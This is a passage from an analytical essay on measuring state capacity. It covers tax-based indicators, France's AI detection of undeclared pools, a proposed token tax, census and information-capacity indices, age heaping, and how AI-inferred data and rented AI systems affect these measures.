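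| The state becomes despotic or absent | Control grows where the state adopts AI first and shrinks where others do | The order of adoption makes no difference |
| Working power passes to whoever routes and drafts | Officials approve nearly every draft and rarely look at what the system left out | Officials catch faulty drafts as often as they did with human drafters |
| Renting AI creates feudal dependence | Work runs normally until the supplier changes its terms, and then the state concedes or stops | The state changes supplier or resumes the work itself at modest cost |

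## Tax revenue as a measure of state capacity

A tax office that adopts AI may bring in more money, and many researchers would read that as a gain in state capacity. Di John (2006), in *The Political Economy of Taxation and Tax Reform in Developing Countries*, calls taxation one of the principal lenses for measuring state capacity. Most people would rather not pay, so a government that gets the money must be able to do several difficult things, which Rogers and Weller (2014), in *Income taxation and the validity of state capacity indicators*, reduce to three. The state must know who the economic actors are (for the shop tax, the list of shops), determine what each of them owes (the valuation), and obtain the money, by force if they don't comply (the bailiff).

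Some taxes meet the conditions much more easily than others. A state can collect customs duties with a few officials at its ports, because the goods have to pass them. Income tax is far harder, because the state has to learn what millions of people earned in every kind of work. Rogers and Weller also quote the political scientist Kurt Weyland, who reasoned that states try especially hard to tax, so a state that has become worse at taxing has probably become even worse at other things. But Soifer warned that a state that taxes well may still do other things badly.

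### A stock that governments build

Besley and Persson (2009), in *The Origins of State Capacity*, treat the power to tax as something a government accumulates by investment, much as it accumulates roads. In their model, anyone can move her work into an informal sector where she pays no tax, but there she keeps only a fraction 1 − τ of what she would have earned. The number τ is the state's fiscal capacity. If she stays in the open and pays tax at rate t, she keeps 1 − t. She therefore stays only if

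1 − t ≥ 1 − τ, which means t ≤ τ.

If τ is 0.3, a tax rate of 35 per cent leads her to hide from the tax office. Hiring auditors and registering businesses raise τ by making hiding more expensive. The government has to pay for this before it knows how much revenue it will need, and it invests more when it expects a need that everyone shares, such as war. Britain introduced its first income tax in the budget of 1798, under pressure from war with France, and the United States introduced one in 1861, during the Civil War.

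Besley and Persson assume that fiscal capacity does not depreciate, though they note that they could allow for depreciation without changing their main results. This seems a fair simplification for trained staff and good records, which decay slowly, but it fits a rented AI system badly. Suppose an office's own people and files let the state enforce a tax rate of up to 20 per cent (τ = 0.2), and the rented system raises that limit to 30 per cent. When the contract ends, the limit drops back to 20 per cent, perhaps overnight. Until then, an economist who looks at revenue cannot tell how much of the state's capacity is rented.

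### Three ratios

Researchers mostly use one of three measures:

tax ratio = total tax revenue ÷ GDP

income-tax share = income tax revenue ÷ total tax revenue

tax effort = actual tax revenue ÷ revenue predicted from the structure of the economy

The prediction used in the third measure, tax effort, comes from comparing many countries. If a state collects 15 per cent of GDP in tax and states with a similar mix of farming, mining and trade usually collect 20, its tax effort is 0.75. A poor farming country that collects 12 per cent when the prediction is 10 scores 1.2, so being poor doesn't lower its score. Rogers and Weller, who call tax effort "relative political capacity", object that it counts easily collected revenue from ports and oil wells the same as income tax.

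They prefer the income-tax share, which includes taxes on people and companies. Using averages for 2006 to 2008, they calculated it for 119 countries and got values from 0.04 to 0.97, with a mean of 0.35. They then tested whether it correlates with things a capable state should produce, but not with things that have little to do with capacity. They ran the same tests on the tax ratio.

| Correlation with | Income-tax share | Tax ratio |
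|---|---|---|
| Access to improved water | 0.28 | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Access to improved sanitation | 0.33 | 0.13 (not significant) |
| Total length of roads | 0.33 | −0.22 |
| Share of roads with paving | 0.12 (not significant) | 0.26 |
| Government effectiveness (perceptions) | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Regulatory quality (perceptions) | 0.46 | 0.17 (not significant) |
| Total population | 0.09 (not significant) | −0.20 |
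| Military share of government spending | 0.02 (not significant) | 0.21 |

The income-tax share does better overall than the tax ratio. Rogers and Weller describe its correlations with infrastructure as uniformly positive and significant, but the correlation with paved roads is not significant, and the tax ratio does better on that measure. Even the strongest correlation, 0.48, accounts for only about 23 per cent of the variation between countries. The correlations also don't adjust for national income, and rich countries tend to have both higher income-tax shares and better infrastructure.

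The correlation between the two measures is only 0.07, so switching from one to the other produces an almost unrelated ranking of countries. Canada, Japan and the United States score in the top quarter on the income-tax share and the bottom quarter on the tax ratio. The reverse is true of Lesotho and Madagascar. Rogers and Weller reasonably find it hard to believe that Lesotho, which got over 40 per cent of its tax from trade, is more capable than Japan. But Iran and Bhutan show the same pattern as Japan, and Estonia the same pattern as Lesotho, which casts some doubt on Rogers and Weller's own measure, the income-tax share.

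### Oil in the accounts

Lieberman (2002), in *Taxation Data as Indicators of State-Society Relations*, shows how much tax measures depend on how accountants classify revenue. He ranked 91 countries by their taxes on income and property as a share of GDP in the early 1990s. Venezuela, which many scholars considered a fairly weak state, came fifth, ahead of Denmark. Lieberman thinks this was probably because its accounts classed oil revenue as income tax. Uruguay, one of the best-developed states in Latin America, came 78th, behind Rwanda. He suggests that its politicians had chosen to tax indirectly and help the poor through spending.

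The income-tax share can also mislead, because a large tax office and a tiny one can produce the same share. In 1990, Finland and Sierra Leone both got 31 per cent of their current revenue from taxes on income and property, but Finland collected more than seven times as much relative to GDP. Another problem is weak data, which *The ICTD Government Revenue Dataset*, by Prichard, Cobham and Goodall, calls a major obstacle to research across countries.

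The general problem in Uruguay's case is that revenue depends on what a government wants as well as what it can do. If a legislature cuts the income tax rate from 25 to 20 per cent, the ratio of tax to GDP probably falls, although the tax office is as capable as before. If the office loses half its auditors in a year when the legislature raises rates, the ratio may not move. Rogers and Weller give this as a reason not to divide revenue by GDP, since the result partly reflects how large people think the state should be. Their own measure has the same problem, since Brunei is an outlier on it because its government has chosen to collect corporate income tax and very little else.

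Dincecco and Wang (2022), in *State Capacity in Historical Political Economy*, call state capacity latent because a state does not always use all of it. They think the distinction between ability and willingness matters less for earlier centuries, when most governments lacked the ability. It matters a good deal for rich states now. One partial remedy is to estimate the tax gap, the difference between what people owe under the law and what they pay. This removes the effect of tax rates, but it doesn't show whose staff or software closed the gap.

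### Employers as tax collectors

States relied on private organisations to collect tax long before they had AI. Under Britain's pay-as-you-earn system, which dates from 1944, employers deduct income tax from wages and send it to the tax office. Employers in many countries also report what each worker earned, and banks report the interest they paid. The tax office can compare these reports with the worker's return. If her employer reports £30,000 and she declares £25,000, a simple program will find the difference without anyone visiting her.

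Consumption taxes work in a similar way. Shops and manufacturers pay them, although customers bear the cost. Lieberman notes that value added tax is designed to enforce itself. A shop needs an invoice to reclaim the tax on its purchases, so it has a reason to demand one, and the invoice records the supplier's sale. Using the tax ratio to measure state capacity has therefore always meant counting work that millions of businesses do for the state.

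Relying on a company for a rented AI system differs from relying on employers to report wages and withhold tax. If an employer goes bankrupt, the tax office loses only the reports on that employer's staff, whereas the failure of an AI supplier could affect every file in the country. Employers also have a legal duty to report, so they can't withdraw because the terms no longer suit them. They supply facts, such as wages, and the tax office decides what follows, but an AI system may supply the decision as well. Withholding does limit the damage if such a system fails, because employers will keep sending money even if no one at the tax office can carry out an audit.

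### Two invented tax offices

An invented example shows how the measures treat this kind of dependence. Two countries each have a GDP of €100 billion and collect €20 billion in tax, of which €8 billion is income tax. Predicted revenue is also €20 billion for both. In each, employers, banks and shops routinely send in €14 billion. Collecting the other €6 billion requires assessing the self-employed, checking returns and pursuing debts. The first country has 6,000 officials for this work, who each bring in €1 million a year. The second has 1,000 officials who each bring in the same amount, and a rented AI system brings in the remaining €5 billion.

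Then the supplier withdraws the system. The second country now collects €14 billion + €1 billion = €15 billion. Assume that €1 billion of the €5 billion it has lost was income tax, since employers still withhold most income tax, and €4 billion was other taxes.

| | Full staff | Few staff and rented AI | The second office after withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax collected | €20 billion | €20 billion | €15 billion |
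| Tax ratio | 20% | 20% | 15% |
| Income-tax share | 40% | 40% | 47% |
| Tax effort | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.75 |

The two offices score equally on all three measures while the system runs. After it stops, the tax ratio and tax effort fall, but too late to serve as a warning. The income-tax share rises from 40% (8 ÷ 20) to about 47% (7 ÷ 15), so by that measure the country looks more capable after losing a quarter of its revenue.

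Whether the second country made a bad bargain depends on how long the revenue shortfall lasts. If it can train 1,000 officials a year, it loses €5 billion in the first year, then €4 billion, €3 billion, €2 billion and €1 billion, a total of €15 billion. Suppose an official costs €50,000 a year and the system rents for €50 million a year. Using the system instead of 5,000 officials saved the country €200 million a year (€250 million − €50 million), so the shortfall equals 75 years of savings. On revenue alone, the arrangement pays only if the chance of losing the system in any year is below about 1.3 per cent. If a second supplier could take over within six months, the loss would be €2.5 billion and the country could accept a risk of up to 8 per cent.

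It is optimistic to assume, as these sums do, that the plumbers will keep paying as much voluntarily after they hear that nobody is checking. The sums also assume that each of the 1,000 remaining officials still brings in only €1 million, which is probably too low, since a sensible manager would send them to the largest debts first.

### Swimming pools from the air

France has used a model to help find unpaid property tax. Owners there pay more if they have a fixed swimming pool, and many had not declared theirs. The tax authority, the DGFiP, built a system called Foncier innovant ("innovative land") to find these pools. A 2025 report by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, describes how it works. A public mapping institute photographs the whole country from aircraft every three years. Algorithms trace the outlines of pools and buildings, and a program compares them with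 what owners have declared. An official then checks every mismatch by hand. If the pool exists, the authority asks the owner to declare it and can bill her for up to four times the annual tax.

A trial that began in nine departments in autumn 2021 found more than 20,000 undeclared pools and brought in €10 million. The authority extended the search to the rest of the mainland a year later, and by June 2023 it had contacted more than 120,000 owners. The deputies' report put the expected extra revenue at about €40 million, and 24matins' *Impôts 2026, l’IA du fisc élargit sa chasse aux abris de jardin* (2026) gives the same figure as the amount recovered. The whole project has a budget of €35.17 million, so it seems to have paid for itself. Part of the revenue was back tax, which the state can collect only once, but the newly listed pools will still bring in some revenue every year.

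More than 60 per cent of the automatic pool detections are wrong. The system has mistaken farm tarpaulins and solar panels for pools, and has assigned pools to neighbouring properties. The authority accepted this error rate because a stricter setting would have missed more real pools. If the same rate applied to the first national search, officials had to check about 300,000 detections to find 120,000 pools. A tax officials' union, cited in ActuIA's *AI and tax fraud*, put the errors in the test phase at 3 to 4 pools in 10, and a union official warned that photographs of mountainous Réunion would be less accurate.

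By November 2026 the authority had moved on to garden sheds and verandas, and Boursorama's *Impôts : après les piscines, le fisc s'attaque aux abris de jardin* (2026) warns owners to expect letters. The authority had already planned to search for all kinds of undeclared structures, and the search was due to reach the last third of departments in 2026.

The supplier's role is unclear. CommentCaMarche's *Piscine, véranda, garage, abri… Voici comment le fisc détecte tout* describes a partnership with Google's Gemini, but Google released the first model of that name two years after the trial began. Social Mag's *Après les piscines, le fisc cible désormais 2 constructions* mentions only satellite images from Google. The Assemblée's account of the system does not name a supplier. The tax authority (DGFiP)'s press kit, *L’intelligence artificielle au service de la lutte contre la fraude*, describes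 the algorithms as open source, which would make it easier for the state to keep running them without the original developer.

France would probably keep most of this revenue if it lost the model, because the pools are now on the tax roll, the photographs belong to a public institute, and officials know how to check them. The model left a lasting record, whereas the system in the invented example had to repeat its work every year. The weak point is staffing. Full-time land-registry surveyor posts fell from 1,156 in 2015 to 816 in 2025, a decline that began well before the pool search. Surveyors fear that in the next phase, when AI helps to update the land register itself, they will be reduced to checking screens and will lose the expertise that local tax commissions rely on. The authority replies that it has raised recruitment and reaffirmed their role.

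None of this would show up in the tax ratio, since €40 million is about 0.0014 per cent of French GDP. Using AI to choose whom to audit involves larger sums and has drawn more criticism. A member of the finance committee of the Assemblée nationale cited the national audit court's finding that data-matching produced 44 per cent of the authority's audits but under 14 per cent of the tax and penalties assessed. That is about a fifth as much per audit as the others, though such audits could still be worthwhile if they take very little time. A later report by the Assemblée nationale argues that the authority adopted data mining hastily to absorb staff cuts and overestimated the returns.

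### When a few firms pay most of the tax

The pool search raised more tax from households that were already paying some. AI might also reduce what households pay, if companies replace workers and the income that used to go to wages goes to the owners of AI systems. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper for a machine-learning conference, borrow a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most a state could raise by taxing labour:

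maximum labour tax revenue ÷ GDP = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of national income that goes to capital, and ε describes how strongly people reduce their taxable work when taxes rise. With α at 0.4 and ε at 0.5, the limit is 0.6 ÷ 1.3, or 46 per cent of GDP. If α rises to 0.8, the limit falls to 18 per cent, and at 0.95 it is about 5 per cent. These limits are calculated from assumed values of α and ε, which are not forecasts.

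A state in that position could still keep its revenue up by taxing the AI companies. A third invented country also has a GDP of €100 billion and collects €20 billion in tax, of which four AI companies pay €15 billion and everyone else pays €5 billion in sales tax. Its tax ratio is 20 per cent, the same as before. If the four companies pay corporate income tax, the income-tax share is 15 ÷ 20, or 75 per cent, which would make this the most capable of the three countries by that measure. If they pay the same amount as a tax on sales of AI services, the share is zero. In either case, the tax office could collect three-quarters of its revenue by dealing with only four companies.

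Lieberman saw the same difficulty with minerals. He cites a study in which mining strongly predicted a country's "capacity" if the researcher counted non-tax revenue, but not if she left it out. He argues that oil money takes little technical or political capacity to collect, so counting it makes rentier states look more capable than they are. He also points out that taxing a society in which one person holds all the wealth would be a very different task from taxing one in which everyone has an equal share. Rogers and Weller would partly disagree about companies, because large firms are good at avoiding tax and a government that makes them pay has shown real ability. That ability is different from reach into society, however, and publishing the share of revenue from the ten largest taxpayers would help to separate the two.

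Irwin and colleagues use the rentier comparison mainly to warn about politics, following Kulveit and colleagues' argument that governments neglect people they no longer need. They cite Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and state that most citizens of such countries live in abject poverty, which is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. A more defensible claim is that a government with oil has less need to bargain with its taxpayers. Norway, which they also class as a rentier state, had a working democracy and a broad tax system before it found oil, and kept both. A country whose tax office already reaches most households when AI revenue arrives might do the same if it maintains that office.

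### A tax on tokens

Irwin and colleagues want researchers to study a token tax as a remedy. Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model reads and produces, and companies usually bill by the token. With a 10 per cent tax, a provider would owe the government 10 cents for every $1 it bills. The tax would go to the country where the customer is, so a state with no AI companies of its own could collect it.

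Enforcement would again rely on third-party reporting. The cloud company whose computers run the model would check the number of tokens against its own logs and report the tax due. If it couldn't verify the number, it would charge a standard amount for that type of model. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model's workings directly. Irwin and colleagues concede that nobody has yet solved the technical problems of the first two stages, so for now the tax would need these audits. If the cloud company and the AI company were the same firm, they would apply the same duties to it, which would leave the firm checking its own figures.

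Irwin and colleagues answer several objections to the tax, with mixed success. High taxes can drive innovative firms abroad, but a firm that moves would still owe the tax on sales to customers in the country it left. Powerful states might also try to block the tax; the United States, for example, threatened tariffs over European taxes on digital services. They suggest that groups of countries act together, which may work for the European Union but offers less to a small state on its own. They also reject the criticism that the scheme would be a bureaucratic nightmare, saying that its cost would be tiny compared with the revenue, but they estimate neither.

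Another objection is that governments should tax computation instead of tokens, since it may be easier to audit. Irwin and colleagues answer that if a company halves the computation it needs to write 1,000 tokens, a tax on computation halves while the token tax stays the same. This is true of a fixed charge per token, but they define their tax as a percentage of the bill, so if the company also halves its price, it would halve too.

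Irwin and colleagues would apply the token tax only to final consumption, to avoid discouraging investment, and would exempt a chatbot that one business sells to another. A firm that replaced its clerks with AI agents would then owe no token tax on the agents, even though the state had lost the income tax the clerks paid.

Companies could also avoid the tax by running openly available models on their own machines, where no cloud company would bill them or report the charge. Irwin and colleagues propose an international register of advanced chips and some monitoring of the hardware. To tax these companies, a state would have to find out who owns the machines and what the owners run on them, which takes far more administrative reach than billing four large suppliers.

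## Census and registration as measures of the state's reach

A government may get most of its tax from a few companies, but a traditional census requires it to reach every household. An enumerator has to find each home and get someone there to answer questions. Brambor, Goenaga and colleagues (2016), in *The Lay of the Land*, an early draft of their work on information and the state, give this as a reason to use the census as a proxy for the state's reach. A researcher can learn about the state in the capital from the money in the treasury and the civil servants in the ministries, but the state can collect reliable information about the whole population only by reaching people where they live.

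Rulers have counted their subjects since Babylon, around 3800 BC, but a modern census demands more. Brambor and colleagues list seven features: a legal duty to answer, a defined territory, full coverage, a separate record for each person, a single short period of counting, regular repetition, and published results. The legal duty does not guarantee cooperation. American enumerators in 1860 had to warn anyone who refused about the penalty, but those in 1870 were instructed to "make as little show as possible of authority". British India held its first simultaneous count on the night of 17 February 1881, and ThePrint's *How the 1881 census redefined colonial rule in India* describes widespread distrust of the enumerators. Indians had often taken census operations for a prelude to taxation, according to an earlier ThePrint article.

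A census helps a state to tax and conscript, but people can also use it to make claims on the state. The United States held its 1790 census to share out seats in Congress, and many early supporters of the British census hoped that statistics would guard against corrupt government.

### Five institutions and one score

In *The Lay of the Land*, Brambor, Goenaga and colleagues (2020) object to measuring state capacity by its results. If a researcher infers a state's capacity from its low crime rate and then uses capacity to explain the crime rate, the argument is circular. Brambor and colleagues prefer to measure resources that help a state carry out almost any policy, and they choose information. Their index covers 85 states from 1789 and measures information capacity, the state's ability to collect, store and process information about its population and territory. The scoring rules are in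 the *Information Capacity Dataset Codebook* (2019) by STANCE, the Lund University research programme that produced the data.

| Component | Score in a given year |
|---|---|
| Statistical agency | 1 once the state has ever set one up, otherwise 0 |
| Civil register of births | 1 if the state keeps one, otherwise 0 |
| Population register, a constantly updated file on every resident | 1 if the state keeps one, otherwise 0 |
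| Census | 30 if it uses a population register, 20 if it is a modern count by enumerators, 10 if it is an older type; minus 1 for every year beyond ten since the last census |
| Statistical yearbook | 10 if a yearbook covers that year; minus 1 for every year without one |

A state that held a modern census in 1990 and no other by 2015 would score 20 − 15 = 5 on the census component.

To combine the five, Brambor and colleagues use an item response model, a method from educational testing. Each state is like a pupil, and each institution is like an exam question. Examiners can't see a pupil's ability, so they treat it as a latent variable, which means they estimate it from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In the usual version for yes-or-no questions,

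chance of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the pupil's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a describes how sharply the question separates strong pupils from weak ones. If a is 1.5, a pupil with an ability of 1 has an 82 per cent chance on an easy question (b = 0) and an 18 per cent chance on a hard one (b = 2). The census and yearbook scores have many levels, so the model estimates a difficulty for each step. A state then gets a high overall score if it has the institutions that only high-scoring states tend to have.

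Two of the coding rules matter for a government that uses AI. The first is that a parish register counts if an official state church runs it, as in the Nordic countries, but not if the church stands outside the state, as in the Catholic world. Ownership therefore matters, though the rules don't cover a state register that runs on a company's computers. The second is that a state that abolishes its statistical agency keeps the point for having had one. A state can therefore lose capacity without its score falling, though this has rarely affected the scores because only France, Germany and Denmark ever abolished their agencies.

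The index rises with some features researchers associate with capable states. Dincecco and Wang find a strong correlation between a country's average score since 1789 and its income per head from 2000 to 2009, though this doesn't show which caused the other. Brambor and colleagues find that information capacity was higher after states extended the vote, but not after political competition increased. The link with tax is closer. In *No taxation without informational foundation*, Vom Hau, Peres-Cajías and Soifer combine cross-country statistics with histories of Argentina and Chile, and conclude that information capacity contributes to the capacity to tax.

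That contribution may depend on politics. *The Limits of Information Capacity* (2026), an article on Napoleon's survey of French land, argues that when politics is unstable, better records may raise revenue only locally. Broadstreet's *State capacity*, an essay by the political scientist Pavithra Suryanarayan, describes research on Colombia, where land records multiplied around the time conservative elites feared expropriation. The landowners accepted a greater risk of taxation in exchange for firmer title to their land.

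### Ages ending in 0 and 5

The index gives full marks for a modern census even if many of its answers are wrong. Lee and Zhang (2013), in *The Art of Counting the Governed*, study how accurately people report their ages in 250 censuses from 84 countries. They use age because much of what makes people learn their exact age comes from the state. People need to know it to vote, enrol in school or draw a pension. They can check it on birth certificates and identity cards, and they learn the arithmetic to work it out at school. In Soviet Central Asia, women had little need to know their exact ages until the government required proof of age to register a marriage. A Moroccan woman told an enumerator that her generation was unrecorded, and could say only that she was 60 but not yet 70.

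People who don't know their age tend to give one that ends in 0 or 5, which demographers call age heaping. The Myers index measures it from the last digits of reported ages:

M = ½ × (|s₀ − 10| + |s₁ − 10| + … + |s₉ − 10|)

Here s₀ is the percentage of people whose reported age ends in 0, and so on up to s₉. If everyone reported their age correctly, each digit should have about 10 per cent, but not exactly, because fewer people are 79 than 70. Myers removed this effect by counting the digits for ages 20 to 79, again for 21 to 80, and so on up to 29 to 88, and adding the ten counts.

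Suppose 22 per cent of reported ages end in 0, 18 per cent end in 5, and 7.5 per cent end in each of the other eight digits. The differences from 10 per cent are 12, 8 and eight times 2.5, which add up to 40. M is half of that, or 20, so at least 20 per cent of people must have given a wrong age. The true figure could be higher, because wrong guesses spread evenly over the digits don't raise M. Switzerland scored 0.15 in 2000, France 0.32 in 2006 and Sierra Leone 22.07 in 2004.

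Lee and Zhang first called what they measured "state presence" and later "legibility". They distinguish it from obedience. Italians who hide income from the tax inspector, for example, are reacting to a state that is present in their lives. On Soifer's three readings, accurate ages are therefore evidence of the state's reach and of one effect on society (people know a fact the state wants from them), but not of obedience.

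Across countries, the Myers index has a correlation of −0.72 with the share of births that are registered (−0.67 after adjusting for national income) and −0.77 with literacy (−0.64 after adjusting). Lee and Zhang also report a significant link with the share of people who have never tried to get an identity document, but it is weak after adjusting for income (0.35, from 23 countries, with a p-value of 0.10). Schooling, which private groups also provide, may explain much of the pattern. *Cognition, Culture, and State Capacity*, on nineteenth-century Italy, finds that heaping only partly reflects education and argues that culture and the state also played a part.

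Some countries score much better than their income would suggest, led by China in 1982 and Rwanda in 1991. In 1994, killers in Rwanda chose their victims by the ethnic group printed on state identity cards. China poses a measurement problem because officials can alter answers after enumerators collect them. *Population Census, State Legibility, and Politics of Data in China* (2024) therefore separates what the state's collection system makes legible from what its reporting system later distorts.

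### County by county

The American South after the Civil War shows how widely a state's reach can vary within one country. *Slavery, Reconstruction, and Bureaucratic Capacity in the American South* (2020), by Suryanarayan and White, compares counties by how widespread slavery had been before the war. During Reconstruction, when the federal government oversaw the defeated states, counties with more slavery had higher taxes per head. After Reconstruction ended, taxes fell in those counties and their bureaucracies were weaker. Suryanarayan and White argue that white elites deliberately weakened the bureaucracy to prevent future redistribution, with support from poorer whites who wanted to protect their racial status.

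One of Suryanarayan and White's measures is the Whipple index, a simpler relative of the Myers index. It equals 100 if there is no heaping, and every 4 points above that means that people rounded about 1 per cent of ages to a multiple of 5. In their online appendix, they report an average of 132 for 914 Southern counties in 1880, which implies that people rounded 8 per cent of ages. The best county scored 101 and the worst 265, which implies rounding of about 41 per cent in the worst county.

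The appendix also looks at white residents alone, in 6,616 enumeration districts. A district whose Black share of the population was one standard deviation higher scored about 16 points higher, or 8 points higher when compared with districts in the same state. Suryanarayan writes in the Broadstreet essay that enumerators did a poorer job of collecting ages from whites in counties with larger Black populations. The pattern is real but weak, since the Black share accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation between districts, and differences in white people's schooling might explain some of the pattern. The evidence that inequality among whites made heaping worse in former slave counties is mixed, because the effect appears when the researchers measure inequality by land but not when they use occupation.

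In colonial India, the state's reach depended partly on who collected the land tax. Lee (2017) notes that in areas under landlords, the colonial state had little or no presence in the villages. The landlords were much like Mann's local notables, and the state did not need to learn much about anyone below them. Land tenure alone is a weak predictor of how well a district's farms later did, and state capacity is a stronger one. An index that counts institutions in the capital would have counted the census toward British India's state capacity in landlord districts and others alike.

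### What the register leaves out

The word legibility comes from the political scientist James C. Scott, who used it for the way states simplify society so that officials can read it. Lee and Zhang retell his account of land law. In many villages, everyone could gather firewood for the family but not for sale, and in hard times a recently married woman without children might be sent back to her parents. Villagers needed to know who was related to whom, while the tax collector needed a map of plots, an estimate of each plot's yield, and the name of one person to bill for each.

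Scott accepts that this kind of simplification is useful. In a passage quoted in an essay from the think tank AEI, he says that "a narrowing of vision" brings a few features into focus and makes them easier to measure. He warns about what happens when officials forget the features left out. His best-known example is German scientific forestry, in which foresters counted only timber and replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species. The first crop grew well, but later ones did badly because the soil had depended on undergrowth, insects and fungi that the foresters had not counted.

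The village's records could lead to the same kind of mistake. If the register names one owner for the wood and omits the neighbours' right to gather fuel there, an official who approves the sale of the trees will not know that he has taken that right away. An enumerator visiting the village might hear about it. A state that stops sending enumerators and combines its existing files instead loses that chance to correct its records, even if the combined file is larger than any census.

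### Counting without knocking

States have long taken censuses from records. Brambor and colleagues treat Sweden's census of 1749 as the first modern one in a populous nation, although it drew on parish registers of births, deaths and marriages rather than door-to-door visits. A register-based census today works in much the same way, using computers to count residents from a population register. The census office needs no enumerators on census day, but it relies on parents to register births and people to report when they move. Under the codebook, a register-based census earns 30 points and a count by enumerators earns 20, so a state scores higher if it no longer sends enumerators to people's homes.

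This ranking reflects the difficulty of maintaining a permanent register. Typical errors are that people who leave the country stay on the list, and that people with little to gain from the state, or something to fear from it, never join.

The United States still tries to contact every household, but in 2020 it filled some gaps from records or by inference. *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023), an expert review by the National Academies, lets readers compare the results. "Proxy" here means a person outside the household, such as a neighbour. The last column comes from a separate survey in which the Census Bureau checked a sample of its entries.

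| How the bureau counted people | Share of people | Ages rounded to 0 or 5 | Correct entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer on paper | 11.8% | 0.28% | 97.1% |
| Answer online | 60.8% | 0.36% | 91.6–96.9% (includes telephone) |
| Interview with a household member | 11.7% | 3.16% | 94.0% (household head), 76.6% (others) |
| Interview with a proxy | 4.3% | 17.44% | 87.4% |
| Government records | 3.0% | 0.22% | 94.5% |

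Government records did about as well as an interview with the head of the household, and clearly better than one with a proxy. The comparison may overstate their quality, since the bureau had reason to use records mainly where it had good ones. The records also lacked age for 3.5 per cent of the people counted this way, race for 18.1 per cent and ethnicity for 28.3 per cent.

If the bureau had no usable information about the people at an address, it imputed the whole household by copying details from another household thought to be similar. The rate of age rounding in these entries was 0.33 per cent, as low as in the online answers, compared with 1.27 per cent for imputed households in 2010. Contact with the people concerned can't explain the low rate, because there was no such contact. The panel suggests that the bureau may have copied from households whose ages were not rounded, but it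 does not know.

This is a serious problem for age heaping as a measure of the state's reach. In the worked example, the country scored 20 on the Myers index. If its statistical office replaced a random half of the answers with imputed ages spread evenly over the final digits, 16 per cent of ages would end in 0, 14 per cent in 5 and 8.75 per cent in each other digit. The index would fall to 10. By this measure the state's reach would have doubled, even though the office had discarded half of the answers people gave.

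Imputation in the American census is growing. In 2010, the bureau imputed about 5 per cent of ages, and in 2020 it filled in about 12 per cent by imputation or from records. About three-quarters of the population were in households that answered on their own initiative in each year, which counts against the usual explanation that fewer people answer. The follow-up of the other households got worse. The rate of age rounding rose from 0.77 to 3.16 per cent in interviews with household members, and from 5.52 to 17.44 per cent in proxy interviews. The pandemic probably explains part of this, because people wanted to end doorstep conversations quickly. But the National Academies panel thinks it would be imprudent to plan the 2030 census on that assumption, since distrust of government may last or grow.

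### Roofs and phones

A predictive model can estimate population in places where the state has neither a recent census nor good records. Enumerators first count everyone in a sample of small areas. The model learns how those counts relate to features in satellite images, such as the number and size of buildings, and then predicts the population of every other area. Developers test it by withholding some of the counts from the model and comparing its predictions with them.

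If enumerators find an average of 5 people per house and the images show 2 million houses, the estimate is 10 million people. The model might be wrong by 40 per cent in a typical neighbourhood, because household size differs between groups such as students and widows. Many of these errors cancel out in larger areas. If they are independent, the typical error for a district of 400 similar neighbourhoods is 40 ÷ √400, or 2 per cent, which is accurate enough to plan a vaccination campaign.

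Ten years later, young people have moved abroad and the average house has 4 people in it. The true population is 8 million, but the roofs look the same, so the estimate is still 10 million, which is 25 per cent too high. The errors don't cancel out, because every neighbourhood is overestimated, and newer images won't reveal the problem. Satellites can track new buildings, but someone has to visit them to learn how many people live there. The model can replace most of a census, but it can't stay accurate for long without some fresh counts. A new survey of a few hundred neighbourhoods might be enough, if the state still has people who can carry it out and residents who will talk to them.

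The sample is also least likely to include the places where the government most needs an estimate. If enumerators can't enter a province because of fighting, the model has to treat houses there as holding as many people as similar houses elsewhere, even though refugees may have filled them or everyone may have fled. The map will still show a number for the province, and a reader could easily take it as a sign that the state knows what is happening there.

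Unlike roofs, phone records show movement, and governments can use them for more than counting, as Togo did to select people for aid. Their weakness for population estimates is that the number of phones differs from the number of people. Small children have no phone, some adults have two, and a price cut can bring a network many new customers without anyone moving house. The office again needs a field survey to estimate the population from the number of phones. It also depends on the phone company, which owns the records and may stop sharing them.

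AI can also help a statistical office process the answers that people do give. A language model could read "looks after the boilers at the hospital" and assign an occupation code, traditionally a clerk's job. This doesn't reduce the state's reach, because the office still has to ask the question and people still have to answer it. The risk is to retained capacity. Experienced clerks can check the model by coding a random sample by hand, and enough of them could do the work without it. If the office has let them all go, it may not notice when a model update assigns 30,000 boiler attendants to a different occupation, and the published figures will seem to show a change in the economy.

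### What an inferred census measures

A good door-to-door census is evidence for all three of Soifer's readings of infrastructural power. The central state was able to organise it, its agents reached the villages, and people knew their ages and were willing to give them. If the state infers the answers instead of collecting them, the census is weaker evidence for the second and third readings.

A register-based census still measures reach, but indirectly, through the clinics, schools and tax offices where people keep their entries up to date. If the clinic in a remote valley closes, births there may go unrecorded, and the state's weaker reach will look like a fall in the number of children. The register also shows one effect of the state on society, since people have to cooperate to stay on it. An estimate from satellite images needs no such cooperation. Outside the sample areas, it measures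 only the capabilities of the central state, and partly those of a company if the company built the model and owns the images.

The estimate is also of little use for many of the things that made the census a good proxy. If a ministry knows only that a district has 10,000 inhabitants, it can decide how many teachers the district needs, but it can't send the inhabitants tax bills because it doesn't have their names. The information capacity index would be slow to reflect this loss. If a state held its last modern census in 2010 and then switched to satellite estimates, its census score would stay at 20 until 2020 and reach zero only in 2040. If the coders accepted the estimates as an old-fashioned count, the score might settle at 10 instead.

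Researchers could get closer to measuring reach if statistical offices published the shares of each district's entries that came from residents, neighbours, records and models. They would also need a regular survey in which interviewers knock on a random sample of doors and record how many people answer. The American figures on correct entries exist only because the Census Bureau ran such a survey after the census, sending interviewers back to ask again.

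## Composite indices of state capacity, digital government and AI use

Oil revenue can inflate a state's tax ratio, and its census score can stay high for years after enumerators stop visiting. If such errors are mostly unrelated, combining many indicators should give a more accurate measure than relying on one. Hanson and Sigman (2021), in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, combine 21 indicators into one capacity score for each state and year from 1960 to 2015.

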